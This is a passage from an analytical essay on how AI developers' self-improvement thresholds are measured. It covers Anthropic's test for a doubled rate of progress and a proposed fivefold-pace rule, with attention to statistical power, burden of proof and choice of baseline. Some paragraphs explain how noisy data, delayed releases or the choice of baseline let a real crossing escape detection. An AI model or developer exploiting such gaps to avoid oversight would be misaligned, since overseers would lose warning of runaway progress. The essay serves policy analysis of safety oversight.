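The data do not show acceleration either. The later slope exceeds the earlier one by 6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.2 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.13. Fieller's method, used earlier for crossing dates, gives a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.13 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, so the rate of progress may have fallen slightly or more than doubled.

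This calculation treats the two slope estimates as independent, which is right if the analyst fits two separate lines. If the lines have to meet at the break, as in a fit with a single bend, an error that raises the meeting point makes the earlier line steeper and the later one flatter, so the estimates are negatively correlated. If the correlation were −0.3, the standard error would rise to 6.6 and p to 0.11.

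The wait for a clearer answer might be short, but the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime. If the estimates stayed the same, the test would exclude a doubling once the later slope's standard error fell to 3.8. With evenly spaced, independent scores, the record after the break would need to be only about a fifth longer.

### Who should have to prove what

Anthropic argues that if its measurement detects no acceleration in capabilities, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing one. This is the common inference from "not significant" to "no effect", and its reliability depends on the test's power. With the standard errors in the example, a test for acceleration would miss a true doubling 15% of the time. If the later slope's standard error were 10, as it easily could be with two or three models, the test would miss it 60% of the time.

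The alternative is to require the developer to show that the slope has less than doubled. The developer controls the models, the internal benchmarks and the release dates, so it is the only party that can collect better data. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. If an inconclusive result counted as "not crossed", the developer would benefit from poor measurement, because the noisiest data would be the least likely to trigger precautions. Drug regulators put the burden of proof on manufacturers for similar reasons. Missing a runaway feedback loop could also do far more harm than taking unnecessary precautions.

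On the other hand, a developer can fail such a test even if its pace of progress has not changed. In the example, such a developer would fail to exclude a doubling 22% of the time, or 62% of the time if the standard error were 10. The record after a break always starts out short, so a strict rule would treat many ordinary releases as crossings. If the precautions are expensive, companies would come under pressure to weaken them or drop the threshold. A threshold that most models cross would also not help anyone identify the dangerous ones.

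The choice also depends on how harmful each mistake is. If all slopes were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the slope has at least doubled would equal the p-value, 8.5%. Precautions would then be worthwhile if missing a real crossing were more than about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm (0.915 / 0.085). For a threshold meant to catch the start of a feedback loop, a factor of 11 does not seem high, which favors putting the burden of proof on the developer. But an inconclusive result can get a milder response than a demonstrated crossing. The developer could take temporary precautions, show its internal data to outside reviewers, and repeat the test on a date fixed in advance.

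Under the policy, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, so an inconclusive slope does not count as a crossing. Once there is a doubling, however, AI only has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 describe the causal condition less precisely, as acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation, which would be harder to establish.

The slope ratio has not decided any of these cases. For Mythos Preview, the most important factor was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic calls this a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer and admits that its basis is hard to show to outsiders. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

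### Whether AI caused the change

Even a well-measured ratio above 2 would not show that AI caused the acceleration. A company could also speed up by hiring more people, buying more computing power or finding a better training method. Anthropic gives four reasons why the bend at Mythos Preview does not reflect a doubling caused by AI:

- Staff who made the main advances said in interviews that they had little help from the AI models of the time.
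- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show what that model contributes.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic calculates would less than double overall progress.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic has shared the details only with some external reviewers. The second reason is sound, but it also exposes a weakness of the threshold, because if a model starts a feedback loop, the slope will reflect it only when the models it helped build come out. The scores since April are the first evidence about Mythos Preview's own effect, and they are still too imprecise to rule out a doubling.

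The productivity argument depends heavily on one number, the elasticity, which describes how strongly overall progress responds to researchers' output. In a simple model,

progress multiplier = productivity multiplier ^ elasticity

Anthropic estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the observed fourfold gain. This implies an elasticity of 0.19, so a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. With an elasticity of 0.4, the same gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a productivity gain of less than sixfold would double it. The fourfold figure is an average of staff members' impressions, which varied widely.

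The ratio of the current slope to the past one can also be below 2 when the threshold has been crossed, because the policy defines the threshold relative to the slope that would exist without AI's help. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 14 points a year to 8, perhaps because good ideas were becoming harder to find. If the actual slope is 16, it is only 1.14 times the past slope but twice what it would have been without AI, so progress would cross the threshold with almost no bend in the trend line.

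Anthropic wrote in its September card that it believes its own use of AI has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. It sees no clear signs of a dramatic acceleration beyond that rate, but this is a comparison with the past. The slope can't show how much progress would have slowed without AI. Estimating that requires other evidence, such as experiments in which some research teams work without AI.

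### A common threshold of five times the trend

OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's similar threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum that all three companies could accept, which is a model causing progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They treat this as producing the same amount of extra progress as Anthropic's doubling. Five times the usual pace for three months gives 15 months of progress, which puts a company 12 months ahead of schedule, as does twice the usual pace for a year. Reaching the fivefold pace takes more advanced AI, so a commitment triggered at that pace is less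 demanding.

Their test compares a company's newest record-setting model with an earlier one released at least three months before it:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / years between the releases

The threshold is crossed if the rate of progress is at least five times the baseline slope. The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If it were continually updated, it would rise with any steady acceleration, and the ratio might never reach five.

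Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Mythos Preview, using scores read off Anthropic's chart. The score rose 16 points from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The new rate was 2.66 times the baseline, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

This conclusion remains fairly well supported after accounting for noise. The intervals in Anthropic's later cards imply a standard error of about 2.5 points per score. If that also applies to the four scores used here and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 4.6. The data therefore exclude a fivefold acceleration (p = 0.03), but they don't show whether the pace doubled. If the true standard error is twice as large, the data no longer exclude a fivefold acceleration (p = 0.18).

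To see how often the rule would raise an alarm, suppose the baseline is known to be 14 points a year. Over three months, the new model then has to gain 17.5 points:

| True pace, relative to the trend | Alarm, 3 months apart, standard error 2.5 | Alarm, 6 months apart, standard error 2.5 | Alarm, 3 months apart, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% |
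| 4 | 16% | 2% | 31% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 84% | 98% | 69% |

The rule rarely gives a false alarm when the pace is normal, but it misses half the cases in which the pace is exactly five times the trend. It almost never triggers when the pace doubles, even if the faster pace lasts for years and puts a company far more than 12 months ahead.

Lowering the factor to two would cause too many false alarms over such a short period. With models three months apart and a standard error of 2.5, a company at its normal pace would set off a false alarm in 16% of comparisons, and would have about a 50% chance of at least one in a year of quarterly releases. To tell a normal pace from a doubled one with a 5% chance of error each way, the models would have to be about ten months apart. A quick test can detect only a very large acceleration, so it makes sense to combine the fivefold rule with a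 slower test for a doubling.

The rule can miss a crossing in other ways. If progress runs at five times the trend for three months and then returns to normal, but the next model comes out after six months, the average is only three times the trend. Delaying a release has a similar effect, and Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before announcing it. Using that date raises the ratio from 2.66 to 3.9, but 3.9 is too high because the calculation still uses the public release date for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic's staff presumably also had earlier.

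The choice of baseline matters even more. The proposal allows either 2024 or the longer period from 2018 to 2024. On the public ECI, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024. A threshold of five times that rate would be about 40 points a year, and Mythos Preview's rate of 43.6 would have crossed it. That rate comes from a different index with a different scale, so this isn't evidence of a real crossing, but the companies would need to agree on the baseline before they knew which models would cross the threshold.

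Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures acceleration from any cause. They suggest checking whether computing power jumped at the same time and whether scores on AI research tasks are also rising unusually fast. They also argue that a rate-based threshold is appropriate even when the cause is uncertain, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic objects that new staff or more computing power would trigger a threshold based only on overall pace. Anthropic is right that the cause matters for detecting a feedback loop, but the pace matters whatever its cause when a company is deciding whether safeguards can keep up with new capabilities, and the company can act on the pace before the cause is known.
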